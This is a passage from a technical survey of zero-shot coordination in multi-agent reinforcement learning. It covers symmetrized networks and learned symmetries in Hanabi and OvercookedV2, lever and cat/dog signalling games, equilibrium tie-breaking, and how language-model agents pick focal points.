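A simpler option is to keep only the memory produced by the original observation. Muglich and colleagues compared this with averaging the memory, using agents trained by independent Q-learning (IQL), in which each agent learns action values as if its partner were part of the environment. The cross-play score was 13.62 with averaging and 13.32 with the simpler option. The standard errors were nearly 0.7, so the difference doesn't show that either is better.

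According to Muglich and colleagues, the network is equivariant however the program handles the memory. This holds for a fixed memory, but not necessarily over a whole game. With the simpler option, a game and its recoloured version can produce different memories, so the later outputs may not match. Averaging prevents this because both versions produce the same memory. But the averaged memory can't record which of the interchangeable colours the agent saw earlier, so the agent has to get this from its current observation. Giving each relabelled copy of the network its own memory would preserve both the information and the proof, but the program would have to store $|G|$ memories.

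### Large groups and two ways to use the symmetrizer

A symmetrized network needs one pass per relabelling for every decision. The passes can run in parallel, but their number grows factorially with the number of interchangeable labels. Five colours have 120 permutations, and ten would have 3,628,800. Training is even more demanding, because every update must go through all the copies.

Muglich and colleagues therefore used small subgroups. If we place the five colours around a circle, the five rotations form the group $C_5$. Adding the five reflections gives a group of ten elements, which they call $D_{10}$. A rotation can take any colour to any other, so even $C_5$ rules out a private code in which only the fifth colour means "discard your first card". Neither group rules out conventions that depend on which colours are neighbours on the circle.

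Averaging over a random sample of relabellings also reduces computation, but it makes the symmetry only approximate. Tahmasebi and Weber (2025) prove in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* that, for a rich enough class of functions, making every function exactly symmetric requires averaging over the whole group. Approximate symmetry requires a number of relabellings that grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. Sampling wouldn't help much in Hanabi, where the five colours can be relabelled in only 120 ways. Their general bound requires about 130 relabellings to reduce the average squared asymmetry to a tenth of its original size. With ten colours, about 400 of the 3.6 million relabellings would be enough.

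The direct approach would be to symmetrize a network with random initial weights and then train it by self-play. Because of the cost, Muglich and colleagues instead tested two cheaper procedures:

- **Train on sampled relabellings, then symmetrize.** During training, the program applies a random relabelling from $G$ to each example in a batch and updates an ordinary network. It adds the averaging over all of $G$ only at test time. Muglich and colleagues call the training stage *G-OP*.
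- **Symmetrize a finished agent.** The designer takes an agent trained by any self-play method and averages its outputs at test time, without further training.

They also prove that other-play's guarantee of being the best choice for two independent designers extends to G-OP if $G$ contains all the symmetries of the task. The Hanabi experiments used only subgroups of these symmetries, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

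### Agents trained for symmetry

Muglich and colleagues trained ten agents with each subgroup, using the same SAD method as Hu and colleagues. They compared these agents with Hu and colleagues' twelve other-play agents, which had trained on all 120 colour permutations. Each pair of agents played 5,000 games.

| Training | Relabellings | Self-play | Cross-play (± standard error) | Games scoring 0 for lost lives |
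|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 120 | 23.93 | 15.32 ± 0.65 | 30.8% |
| G-OP, then symmetrized | 5 | 23.96 | 15.45 ± 0.47 | 24.3% |
| G-OP, then symmetrized | 10 | 23.95 | 16.08 ± 0.42 | 19.7% |

Agents with five relabellings did about as well as agents trained on all 120. Agents with ten averaged 0.76 points more than other-play agents, but that is only about one standard error of the difference. The groups also came from different training efforts, and Hu and colleagues had mixed four network architectures. Muglich and colleagues warn that average cross-play scores can change greatly with the architecture, the batch size, the random seeds and even the number of processors used for simulation. These results are therefore weak evidence that the symmetrized agents are better overall.

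The difference in lost games is larger. Those games score 0, so the average score in the remaining games works out to 22.1 for other-play, 20.4 with five relabellings and 20.0 with ten. The symmetrized agents lost all their lives less often, but they scored fewer points when they survived.

### Symmetrizing finished agents

The test-time experiments are more informative because they compare the same agents with and without averaging. Muglich and colleagues used twelve SAD agents, ten IQL agents, the twelve other-play agents, and five agents trained by off-belief learning (OBL), which gives little weight to private codes.

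| Agents | Cross-play, unchanged | Averaged over 5 | Averaged over 10 | Lost all lives, unchanged | Lost all lives, averaged over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 ± 0.34 | 3.61 ± 0.38 | 3.61 ± 0.39 | 87.2% | 82.0% |
| IQL | 10.53 ± 0.78 | 13.57 ± 0.66 | 13.62 ± 0.65 | 39.4% | 33.3% |
| Other-play | 15.32 ± 0.65 | 16.07 ± 0.59 | 16.48 ± 0.53 | 30.8% | 24.6% |
| OBL | 23.77 ± 0.06 | 23.77 ± 0.05 | 23.89 ± 0.04 | 0.56% | 0.22% |

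Averaging over ten relabellings raised all four scores. Muglich and colleagues tested these gains with one-tailed permutation tests, which estimate how often a gain this large would arise if averaging made no difference. The p-values were at most 0.00028 for SAD, IQL and other-play, and between 0.08 and 0.10 for OBL. The OBL gain could therefore be due to chance, and averaging over five relabellings gave no gain.

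The standard errors may understate the uncertainty in all these results. Wolski and colleagues point out that when researchers pair every agent with every other, each agent appears in many pairs, so the scores aren't independent. A few weak agents can then lower a large share of the scores.

IQL agents gained the most, about 3 points. One of them had learned to treat a hint of the fourth colour as an instruction to discard the first card. After symmetrization, its responses to different hints became more consistent. SAD agents gained about 1 point but still lost all their lives in 82% of games, so removing colour conventions was far from enough to make them good partners.

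The symmetrizer also improved other-play agents, even though they had already trained on all the colour permutations. Since it leaves an equivariant network unchanged, the improvement shows that other-play had not made these agents fully equivariant. An agent can still assign different values to equivalent moves, especially in situations it rarely encountered during training.

Symmetrizing can also make an agent worse. If a policy behaves in unrelated ways under different relabellings, the average can be close to random play. Muglich and colleagues explain this with the law of large numbers. If each relabelling gives an unrelated set of probabilities over $k$ actions, and no action is favoured on average, then averaging over many relabellings brings the probability of each action close to $1/k$. The resulting policy is equivariant, but a partner can learn almost nothing from its moves. Averaging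 action values has a similar problem, because strong preferences for different actions can cancel out, and the choice of move can then depend on small errors.

Muglich and colleagues suggest that this may be why SAD agents lost 82.0% of games with ten relabellings and 81.9% with five, but the difference is too small to need an explanation. In these experiments, every type of agent did at least as well with averaging as without it, so their behaviour under different relabellings must have been similar enough for the average to be useful. G-OP encourages this similarity during training, before the averaging begins.

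### Data augmentation or a built-in constraint?

Training on relabelled examples is a form of *data augmentation*, which means adding transformed copies of the data. Muglich and colleagues conclude from the other-play result that augmentation isn't enough and that the symmetry has to be part of the model. Results on other tasks are more mixed.

For some simple statistical methods, augmentation and averaging are equivalent. Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026) show in *Data Augmentation* that when an estimator is linear in the data, fitting it to transformed copies of the data gives the same result as fitting it to the original data and averaging afterwards. They also show that a small random sample of transformations can provide the full statistical benefit of augmentation, though not exact symmetry. Neural networks are not linear in this sense, so augmentation and averaging can give different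 results.

Some of the difference comes from what happens at test time. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) trained small networks to classify points in a pattern with a known rotational symmetry. Networks trained on all the rotations but tested only on the original input failed to reach 80% accuracy in cases where the symmetric network succeeded. When Adly also averaged their outputs over the rotations at test time, they matched the symmetric network exactly. This is expected, because these networks already averaged over all the rotations in the training loss, so adding the same average at test time made the two models the same. G-OP, by contrast, trains on one random relabelling of each example at a time.

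How the designer builds in the symmetry can also affect how fast a network learns. In the video game Pong, where flipping the screen swaps "up" and "down", van der Pol and colleagues compared networks made of equivariant layers with two alternatives. One flipped training examples at random. The other ran an ordinary network on both the original and the flipped screen and averaged the two policies, which is essentially the whole-network symmetrizer for a two-element group. The network with equivariant layers learned faster than both. Averaging outputs guarantees symmetry, but it doesn't make the individual layers share what they learn the way equivariant layers do.

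With little data, augmentation can even do better than an equivariant network. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) compares the two approaches at predicting properties of molecules. The equivariant network's error fell faster as the training set grew, but the augmented network was sometimes more accurate on small training sets. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) reviews similar disagreements. One study it cites found no advantage for equivariant networks in image classification. Another found a large advantage in dividing spherical images into regions, and larger augmented networks and more data didn't eliminate it.

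A small asymmetry can matter more in coordination than in these tasks, none of which involves a partner. A model that treats two orientations of a molecule slightly differently makes slightly different predictions for them. But a greedy Hanabi agent that values a red hint at 10.01 and an equivalent blue hint at 10.00 will always choose red, and its training partner can learn to treat that choice as a signal. This is a good reason to prefer exact symmetry for coordination, even where augmentation is enough for prediction.

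Both approaches require the designer to know the symmetries and write them into the program. That is easy for five card colours, but *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) notes that finding the symmetries of a large task automatically can be computationally infeasible.

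## Can agents discover symmetries they were not given?

When a task exists only as a large simulator, someone has to find its symmetries before other-play or a symmetrizer can use them. Newer variants of other-play, such as the one by Benintendi and colleagues, also require this.

### Why exact symmetries are hard to find

A Dec-POMDP can be drawn as a graph, with a node for every state, action and observation, and links labelled with probabilities and rewards. A symmetry, or *automorphism*, is a renumbering of the nodes that preserves every link and its label. Trying every renumbering is infeasible even for small tasks. A player in two-player Hanabi has 20 actions, which alone can be permuted in about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ ways.

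*Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (Bullard, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) calls the general problem NP-hard, citing a 1981 paper by Anna Lubiw. This is probably too strong, because Lubiw's hardness results concern versions with extra requirements, such as that the automorphism must move every node. Without such requirements, the problem is about as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from their node names, and the best algorithms for that are much faster than any known for NP-hard problems.

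The size of the graph is a bigger obstacle in practice. A Hanabi deck has about $10^{56}$ distinguishable orders, so no program could store the graph, let alone search it. An agent that learns by trial and error also lacks the table of transition probabilities.

### Comparing trained policies

Bullard and colleagues search the policies instead of the task. Agents only need the symmetries that turn one optimal policy into another that clashes with it. Since training is equally likely to produce either one, a batch of independent runs should contain examples of both. Their method, *quasi-equivalence discovery* (QED), repeats three steps:

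1. Train several joint policies with other-play, using the relabellings found so far. In the first round there are none, so this is ordinary self-play.
2. For each pair of joint policies, look for a relabelling of observations and actions that makes the second behave as much like the first as possible.
3. Keep the relabellings that give a close match, and stop when cross-play is about as good as self-play.

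Bullard and colleagues tested QED on a signalling game. A sender sees one of five goals and takes an action, and a receiver sees the action and guesses the goal. Actions use different amounts of energy, and some goals are more common than others, with the most common appearing about 44% of the time. Using low-energy actions for common goals saves energy, so agents that have not trained together can use this pattern to coordinate.

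In the harder version, the sender has 17 actions. One has the lowest cost, and the other 16 form four groups of four, with equal costs inside each group. Self-play teams chose one action from each group arbitrarily. The score is roughly the probability of guessing the right goal. These teams scored 0.95 with their own partners but only 0.24 in cross-play, while always guessing the most common goal would have scored 0.44. QED scored 0.93 in both settings, the same as other-play with the true symmetries.

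Keeping only the best self-play runs raised the cross-play score to 0.57, close to the 0.58 expected by chance. That figure assumes that the most common goal always succeeds and that two runs have a one-in-four chance of having chosen the same action for each of the other goals.

QED depends on the structure of this game. When messages were free or all goals were equally common, its cross-play score fell to between 0.20 and 0.27. The policies were also tiny, with no hidden layers. Bullard and colleagues warn that poorly trained policies can lead QED to learn the wrong equivalences, which is a serious problem in larger tasks, where few runs reach an optimum.

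### The cat/dog game

Conventions can also clash when the task has no exact symmetry, as in a small signalling game. Alice sees a pet, which is a cat or a dog with equal probability. She can turn a light on or off as a signal to Bob, give up some reward to reveal the pet to him, or bail out. Bob then guesses the pet or bails out himself. Forkel and colleagues describe the original game, and in 2025 Muglich and colleagues changed its rewards for their work on learned symmetries. The last three rows of the table follow from the rewards.

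| | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Light on / light off | 0 / 0 | 0.01 / 0 |
| Reveal the pet | −3 | −5 |
| Alice bails / Bob bails | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0.5 |
| Correct guess: cat / dog | 10 / 10 | 10 / 11 |
| Wrong guess | −10 | −10 |
| *Light code, both agree* | *10* | *10.505* |
| *Light code, opposite meanings* | *−10* | *−9.995* |
| *Always reveal, then guess* | *7* | *5.5* |

In the original game, swapping the names "on" and "off" is an exact symmetry. The swap turns the code "on means cat" into "on means dog", so each code has an other-play value of 0. Other-play therefore selects revealing, which earns 7 with any partner.

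In the variant, swapping on and off changes a reward of 0.01, and swapping cat and dog changes a reward of 10 into 11. The only exact symmetry left is the identity, so other-play becomes self-play. But the two codes are still incompatible, and they still have equal returns because the light is on half the time under either.

The five self-play agents that Muglich and colleagues trained on the variant averaged −2.11 in cross-play. Five agents that used learned symmetries scored 5.50, the full value of revealing. The negative score is partly due to the small population. If three agents adopt one code and two the other, six of the ten pairs clash and the average is about −1.8. In a large, evenly split population, the average would be about 0.26, still far below the 5.50 from revealing.

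Training a ladder of agents, as Hu and colleagues did in Hanabi, also fails here. Since the bottom player acts at random, Alice has no reason to give up reward to show Bob the pet when he ignores it. Muglich and colleagues report that such methods converge on bailing, for a return of 1.

### Symmetries of the best policies

Muglich and colleagues define an *expected return symmetry* by its effect on good policies. It is a relabelling of actions and observations that turns every self-play-optimal policy into another self-play-optimal policy. It doesn't have to preserve each reward and transition along the way. In symbols,

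$$\Phi^{ER} = \{\phi : \phi(\pi) \in \Pi^{\alpha}_{*} \text{ for every } \pi \in \Pi^{\alpha}_{*}\},$$

where $\Pi^{\alpha}_{*}$ contains the policies with the highest return among those that keep exploring in a particular way:

$$\pi^i(a^i \mid \tau^i) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^i_\pi(\tau^i, a^i)}{\alpha}\right).$$

Here $Q^i_\pi(\tau^i, a^i)$ is agent $i$'s expected return after taking action $a^i$ with history $\tau^i$, and the temperature $\alpha$ sets how much the agent explores. Every action has nonzero probability, and actions with higher expected return are more likely.

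The exploration matters because a policy's return doesn't depend on situations that never arise. If Alice always uses the light, for example, we could scramble what Bob sees after a reveal, so that a revealed cat looks like a dog, without changing the return. If that scrambling counted as a symmetry, other-play would make revealing useless, even though it is the only strategy that works with strangers.

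Rare random moves would rule this out only if some inferior actions were more likely than others. If all were equally likely, Alice would reveal and bail equally often, and swapping the two would leave the return unchanged. With the exponential rule, she reveals more often than she bails because revealing is worth more with a Bob who guesses correctly, so the swap lowers the return.

The cat/dog scores come from the first version of the work, which used the weaker rule. Under the exponential rule, the on/off swap narrowly fails to qualify because the 0.01 for switching on the light slightly changes how often Alice should explore each signal. The latest version replaces the game with one in which the match is exact. Two players earn 1 in total by both choosing 0 or both choosing 1, but the two choices lead through different states, so swapping them is an expected return symmetry but not a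 symmetry of the task.

Every exact symmetry of the task is also an expected return symmetry. It leaves the return of any joint policy unchanged, and working backwards from the last step shows that it also preserves the value of each action, with the labels changed to match:

$$Q^i_{\phi(\pi)}(\phi(\tau^i), \phi(a^i)) = Q^i_\pi(\tau^i, a^i).$$

The relabelled policy therefore explores by the same rule and is still optimal. Both sets are groups, so the exact symmetries form a *subgroup*, a smaller group inside the larger one.

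A larger symmetry group makes agents prepare for more kinds of partner, but the group can be too large. If it contains only the do-nothing relabelling, other-play is the same as self-play. If it contains every possible map from policies to policies, an agent has to prepare for mostly terrible partners, and its best strategy is the one that suits a partner who plays at random. Muglich and colleagues want a group that covers the partners other designers are likely to produce and leaves out policies that no sensible designer would use. They argue that expected return symmetries come close.

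### Learning the transformations

The learning procedure starts with a pool of policies trained separately by self-play. Their weights stay fixed, and only the relabelling is trained. In Hanabi, the program chooses two actions to swap, such as a red hint and a rank-5 hint, and a neural network learns to alter the observations to match. The agents play with these altered observations and swapped actions, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network to raise their score:

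$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[J(\phi(\pi))\big].$$

Since the original policies are already close to optimal, a high score means that the relabelling has preserved their return.

This objective doesn't make the relabellings behave like a group. A second round of training therefore adds two regularisers:

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[(1-\lambda_1)\,J(\phi(\pi)) + \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi_i,\phi_j} J\big(\phi_i\,\phi\,\phi_j(\pi)\big)\Big] - \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[d\big(o, \phi(\phi(o))\big)^2\Big].$$

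The term weighted by $\lambda_1$ covers composition. It places the new relabelling between two from the first round and rewards it if the combination still leads to good play. The term weighted by $\lambda_2$ covers inversion. Swapping two actions twice restores them, so relabelling an observation twice should restore it too. The distance $d$ measures how far the result is from the original observation.

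Two-player Hanabi has 190 possible swaps of two actions. Muglich and colleagues tried 64 random swaps in each round, using the same swap for both players, and kept the 11 relabellings that best preserved the return. They then applied these relabellings to six policies outside the pool. The policies in the pool averaged 24.04 before any relabelling.

| Training of the relabellings | Score after one | After two in a row | After three | Error after applying one twice |
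|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without regularisers | 22.88 | 21.10 | 20.36 | 31.4% |
| With regularisers | 23.32 | 22.16 | 20.94 | 16.7% |

Exact symmetries would keep the full score in every column, with no error. The regularisers help, but three relabellings in a row still lower the score by about 3 points, so the learned set only roughly approximates a group. Forkel and colleagues also note that the procedure isn't guaranteed to find all the exact symmetries.

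Most of the learned relabellings are probably not exact symmetries. Only 10 of the 190 swaps exchange two colour hints, so a random sample of 64 contains three or four on average. The others exchange actions that the rules treat differently, such as a colour hint and a rank hint. These swaps let the method target conventions that colour permutations leave intact, such as "any colour hint means play your fifth card".

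In a simpler test, the method did recover exact symmetries. Two players chose among three interchangeable levers for two rounds, and each of five agents independently learned exactly the six permutations of the levers.

### Results in Hanabi

In the main experiment, Muglich and colleagues trained three populations of five agents with independent PPO (IPPO), a standard method in which each agent updates its own policy. The first population used plain self-play, the second used other-play with all 120 colour permutations, and the third used other-play with learned symmetries. Each agent in the third population trained its own pool and learned its own 11 relabellings, as separate designers would have to.

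| Training | Self-play | Mean cross-play | Median cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| IPPO + 120 known symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| IPPO + 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

The learned symmetries added 13 points to the cross-play score of agents that knew the exact ones, and barely lowered their self-play score. The agents still used conventions. The learned-symmetry agent with the best cross-play score used a rank hint to mean "play your fifth card", and did so more consistently than the best agent trained with colour permutations. The relabellings seem to have made separate runs more likely to settle on the same convention.

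Five agents make only ten pairs, and each agent appears in four of them. Wolski and colleagues found in Yokai that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several distinct values, so a few training runs can miss whole clusters. The published standard errors don't capture this uncertainty. Plain IPPO has a standard error of 0.17, but its mean of 4.02 and median of 0.12 imply that pairs differed by several points. That would give a standard error of nearly 1 even if all 20 seatings were independent, so the 0.17 probably measures variation between games. The learned symmetries lead by enough that the result would hold even with a much wider margin of error. Their mean and median are also close, so a few lucky pairs can't explain the lead.

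The size of the improvement also depends on a weak baseline. In Hu and colleagues' 2020 experiments, other-play with known symmetries scored 15.32. With their auxiliary task, it scored 22.07, slightly above the score for learned symmetries here. Forkel and colleagues later reached 24.45 with IPPO alone by giving it a stronger incentive to act randomly, as discussed in a later section.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Muglich and colleagues ran the regularised training for 2.25 billion game steps per relabelling. If all 64 swaps got the full run, each agent needed 144 billion steps, on top of those for the first round, the six policies in its pool and the five final policies from which it chose one. Searching every combination of swaps for the two players would take 36,100 runs. The training also works only if the network initially leaves observations unchanged.

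### Results in OvercookedV2

OvercookedV2, where players move at the same time, gave a less favourable result. Muglich and colleagues used one kitchen layout and a different learning objective. For each pair of policies in the pool, they searched for a relabelling $\phi$ that makes the second a good partner for the first:

$$\max_{\phi}\; J_{XP}(\pi_i, \phi(\pi_j)).$$

This version also learns the change to the actions, but it assumes that some policies in the pool are relabelled versions of each other.

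| Training | Self-play | Mean cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 162.33 | 6.74 |
| IPPO + learned symmetries | 27.81 | 15.8 |

Cross-play scores more than doubled, but self-play scores fell by 83%. The gap between the two, which Muglich and colleagues emphasise, shrank almost entirely because self-play got worse. It is a poor measure of success here, since agents that never served a soup would have no gap at all. If a soup earns 20 points, as in the original Overcooked, the learned-symmetry agents served less than one soup per game on average in cross-play.

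Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often an agent meets its own training partners. Based on average scores, plain IPPO does better in this kitchen if more than about 6% of games are with those partners. In Hanabi, the learned symmetries do better unless more than 98% of games are with training partners.

The relabellings themselves may cause the loss. If they turn good policies into bad ones, other-play makes agents prepare for incompetent partners and give up strategies that need a competent one. Alternatively, this kitchen may have no strategy that is both productive and safe with unfamiliar partners. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A later section covers the harm from imposing false symmetries.

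Muglich and colleagues say that their method depends heavily on the policies in the pool. It also searches only for one-to-one relabellings of actions and observations, so it can't connect strategies that differ in more complicated ways.

### Learning symmetries from recorded data

*MIRROR* (2026), a more recent method, looks for symmetries in the task itself. It is for single robots that see only part of their surroundings, and it uses short records of what the robot observed, what it did, what it observed next and what reward it received. It learns to transform observations and actions together so that the transformed records look like real ones, using an adversarial objective. In the usual form of such training, a second network learns to distinguish real records from transformed ones, while the first learns to produce transformed records that the second classifies as real.

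A policy that imitates the recorded behaviour then averages over these transformations, much as the symmetrizer does. In simulation, this raised success rates by up to 9.66 percentage points over ordinary imitation. The improvement is in how well one robot learns its task, which is little evidence of whether separately trained agents would work together.

Learning from records doesn't require a pool of near-optimal policies, but the result depends on what the records contain. If a robot always reached for objects from the left, its mirrored records would look unlike anything in the data, and the method could miss a reflection symmetry that the task has.

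## When is symmetry not enough to pick out one policy?

Even if designers know every symmetry of a task and use all of them in training, other-play can have several best solutions, each robust to relabelling but incompatible with the others. Agents from two teams that use the same method can then fail to coordinate with each other, even though neither team relied on an arbitrary colour or lever.

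### Labels, precedents and focal points

Game theorists call the general problem *equilibrium selection*. A game can have several equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where no player gains by changing alone, and players who can't talk have to settle on the same one. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed a method for choosing one in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). They required that renaming the strategies change only the names in the solution, so their method can't single out one of nine identical levers.

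Thomas Schelling's *focal points* rely on the labels that Harsanyi and Selten set aside. A focal point is an option, such as a famous meeting place in New York, that stands out to everyone, often for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. Treutlein and colleagues leave out this kind of outside information, along with social norms such as which side of the road to drive on. They ask what players can agree on from the structure of the task alone.

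Players who meet repeatedly can create their own focal points. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied partners who have the same preferences but don't know how the other will choose among several equilibria. If they happen to match once, that match becomes a precedent for both to follow. In some of the paper's examples, players hoping to set a useful precedent make early moves that look like mistakes because another move would have done better.

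*Optimal protocols for the most difficult repeated coordination games* (2020) analyses repeated play by tracking how a game's symmetry group changes from round to round. The players' earlier actions can distinguish options that were interchangeable at the start.

### The lever game with two rounds

A small example shows how symmetry can help and where it fails. Two players each pull one of several identical levers, see what the other pulled, and then pull again. Each round earns 1 if they pull the same lever and 0 otherwise. The players have no shared names for the levers, and nothing marks either of them as "player one".

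With three levers, the players can only guess in the first round, so they match with probability 1/3. If they match, both repeat the same lever. If they miss, only one lever remains untried, and both can choose it. With this policy, they always match in the second round, so the expected return is 1/3 + 1 = 4/3.

With two levers, the players match in the first round half the time. After a match, they can both repeat, but they can also both switch, because only one other lever exists. Either rule guarantees a second match. After a miss, they have to guess again. The expected return under either rule is

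$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac54.$$

If one player repeats after a match and the other switches, they always miss in the next round, and the return falls to 1/2 + 0 + 1/4 = 3/4. In a population split evenly between the two rules, the average return is 1, the same as if players ignored the first round and guessed both times.

Other-play can't choose between "repeat" and "switch" because each relabelling lasts for a whole episode. Swapping the names of the two levers therefore doesn't change whether a player repeats or switches. The symmetries that Muglich and colleagues learn from policies don't help either, since they also relabel actions and observations, and no such relabelling turns one rule into the other.

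The number of levers determines whether a tie arises:

| Levers | After a match | After a miss | Best expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both repeat, or both switch | Guess | 5/4 |
| 3 | Both repeat | Pull the untried lever | 4/3 |
| 4 | Both repeat | Guess between the two tried levers, or between the two untried ones | 7/8 |
| 10 | Both repeat | Guess between the two tried levers | 13/20 |

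Four levers also produce a tie, this time after a miss. Guessing between the two tried levers and guessing between the two untried ones both succeed half the time if both players do the same, but the players can never match if they do different things. With five or more levers, guessing among the untried ones succeeds less often, so the tie disappears.

The three-lever solution also depends on the players being interchangeable. If both knew who was player one, "move to player one's lever" would work just as well after a miss as "move to the untried lever", but they would miss again if each followed a different rule. A designer who relabels levers but not players could therefore get a tie between policies in this game too.

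Published accounts of these games use different payoffs. Treutlein and colleagues subtract 1 for a miss. Muglich and colleagues describe the same penalty in words, but their formula gives 0 for a miss, and their expected return of 4/3 for the three-lever strategy matches the formula. With the penalty, that return would be 2/3. The same strategies are best either way, because the penalty changes a two-round return of $x$ to $2x - 2$.

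### Breaking ties between the best solutions

Treutlein and colleagues used the two-lever game to show that other-play can fall short in what they call the *label-free coordination problem*. The goal in this problem is to find one learning algorithm to recommend to all designers, who train on randomly renamed copies of a task, as described earlier. An algorithm that sometimes learns "repeat" and sometimes "switch" maximises the other-play objective every time, but two designers who use it will often end up with incompatible policies, so an algorithm that always learned "repeat" would do better.

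Treutlein and colleagues fix this with a *tie-breaking function*, which ranks the best solutions so that every designer selects the same one. The function must give a policy and its relabelled versions the same rank, because the designers have different names for everything. They prove that other-play with such a function is optimal in the label-free problem. Because the names are random, no algorithm that all the designers share can beat the highest other-play value, and designers who agree on a solution reach that value.

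In practice, each designer trains several policies with other-play and keeps the one with the highest score. To score a policy, the program uses a neural network with random weights, which all designers share, to turn the record of each episode into a number, then averages the numbers over 2,048 episodes. Before scoring, the program replaces each lever's name with its order of appearance, so "lever 2, then lever 2" becomes "0, 0" and "lever 2, then lever 1" becomes "0, 1". This lets the network distinguish repeating a lever from switching levers without receiving the levers' names.

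Treutlein and colleagues tested this on the two-lever game and on an asymmetric game with three rounds. In the first two rounds of the asymmetric game, the players earn 1 for matching on either of two levers and lose 1 for anything else. In the last round, the first player earns 1 for the team by pulling a third lever. This difference in roles makes the players distinguishable, so a policy can specify which of them switches to the other's lever after a mismatch. Either player could be the one to switch, and after a match both could repeat or both could switch, which gives four incompatible solutions.

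Of the 320 policies trained for the two-lever game, 51% fell into one class and 49% into the other. Of the 320 trained for the asymmetric game, the four solutions made up 44%, 21%, 19% and 16%. The table shows the average cross-play score by the number of policies each designer could choose from. Each miss carries a penalty of 1. With only one policy to choose from, the method is ordinary other-play.

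| Game | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levers | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Asymmetric | 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.75 | 1.90 | 1.96 | 1.97 | 2.00 |

Eight policies are enough in the two-lever game because a designer goes wrong only if none of them follows the favoured rule, which happens about one time in 256. The asymmetric game requires more policies because some of its solutions are rarer.

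Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless consider their own fix unsatisfactory. Designers who share the weights of a random scoring network have agreed on an arbitrary convention in advance, which zero-shot coordination was meant to rule out. The random networks were also poor at picking out natural conventions. In the two-lever game, only 4 of the 20 networks tested favored "repeat", which Treutlein and colleagues consider the reasonable choice. A shared preference for simple policies would be a less arbitrary way to break the tie.

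In the asymmetric game, they object to all four solutions because a player's unrelated job in the last round is a poor basis for deciding who moves. They would prefer both players to guess after a miss. Players who did this, and repeated their actions after a match, would earn 1.5 on average. This is below the optimum of 2, so no optimal algorithm for the label-free problem can learn this policy. But 1.5 is well above the 0.90 that ordinary other-play earned in cross-play, so designers with no way to break ties would do better with this policy.

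Adding symmetries doesn't always help. Harsanyi and Selten's method treats a player's decision after each possible history as if a separate agent made it, so a symmetry can rename the levers in the second round independently of the first. Treutlein and colleagues point out that in the ten-lever game, players then can't use a successful match in the first round to coordinate in the second, because "the same lever as before" no longer means anything. They have to guess in both rounds, for a return of 0.2 instead of 0.65. Treating decisions this way would also stop players from learning what each other's messages mean. Other-play has the opposite problem in the two-lever game. It recognises too few symmetries there, so it doesn't prepare a player who repeats for a partner who switches, or the reverse.

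Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the label-free problem doesn't capture the aim of zero-shot coordination. They propose a version in which designers can share high-level ideas for an algorithm but not random seeds, parameters or code. They acknowledge that this version has no straightforward mathematical definition, because the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

### Do ties explain the gap in Hanabi?

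Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties between the best solutions may explain other-play's gap in Hanabi, where SAD agents scored 23.93 in self-play but 15.32 in cross-play. The agent that used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card" fits this explanation. Another team could use every colour hint to mean "play your first card", and if both rules earn the same score, other-play gives no basis for choosing between them.

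Ties probably don't explain the whole gap. The symmetrizer also improved these agents, so training had left some colour preferences in place. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, smaller networks and the auxiliary task were both associated with better cross-play, although neither adds a symmetry. They may have acted as informal tie-breakers by making separate runs more likely to settle on the same solution. No experiment has measured how much of the gap comes from ties.

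### When the labels mean something

Language models read a description of the task in words, so they can use the labels that other-play discards. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these labels give the models useful focal points. It compares models that choose each move themselves with models that write a program to play the whole game.

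Two versions of a small card game show that labels can both help and hurt. The first player holds card 1 or card 2 and chooses A, B or C, and the second player sees that choice before acting. In the modified version, two codes earn 10: A for card 1 and C for card 2, or the reverse. B earns a safe 8. Pairs of programs written by different models averaged 9.53, because nearly all the programs followed alphabetical order and used A for card 1. A method that ignored the labels would have chosen B.

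In the original version, only the reverse code always earns 10, so the structure of the game picks out one solution, and methods that ignore labels find it easily. But some of the models' programs still used alphabetical order, and the average score between different models fell to 6.48.

Hayler and colleagues also built a game in which one lever pays 1.01, slightly more than the others, and another has a big red arrow pointing at it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the better-paying lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs. Both levers are sensible focal points, but the models had no shared rule for choosing between them.

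Some apparent focal points appeared in only one model's reasoning. In the cat/dog game from the previous section, Gemini 3 Pro treated "light on" as the natural signal for a cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural signal for a dog. Alphabetical order is also unreliable, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German. Newer models varied widely in how often they paid to reveal the animal instead of relying on the light. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 paid 74% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol paid 11% of the time.

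Without useful labels, the models also struggled to build on precedents. In a ten-round game with five equal levers, each player saw the levers numbered in its own fixed, random order. GPT-5.2 averaged 7.24 matches with a copy of itself, and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 6.08. Two players who repeated their choice after a match, and otherwise each picked at random between the two levers just tried, would average about 8.4.

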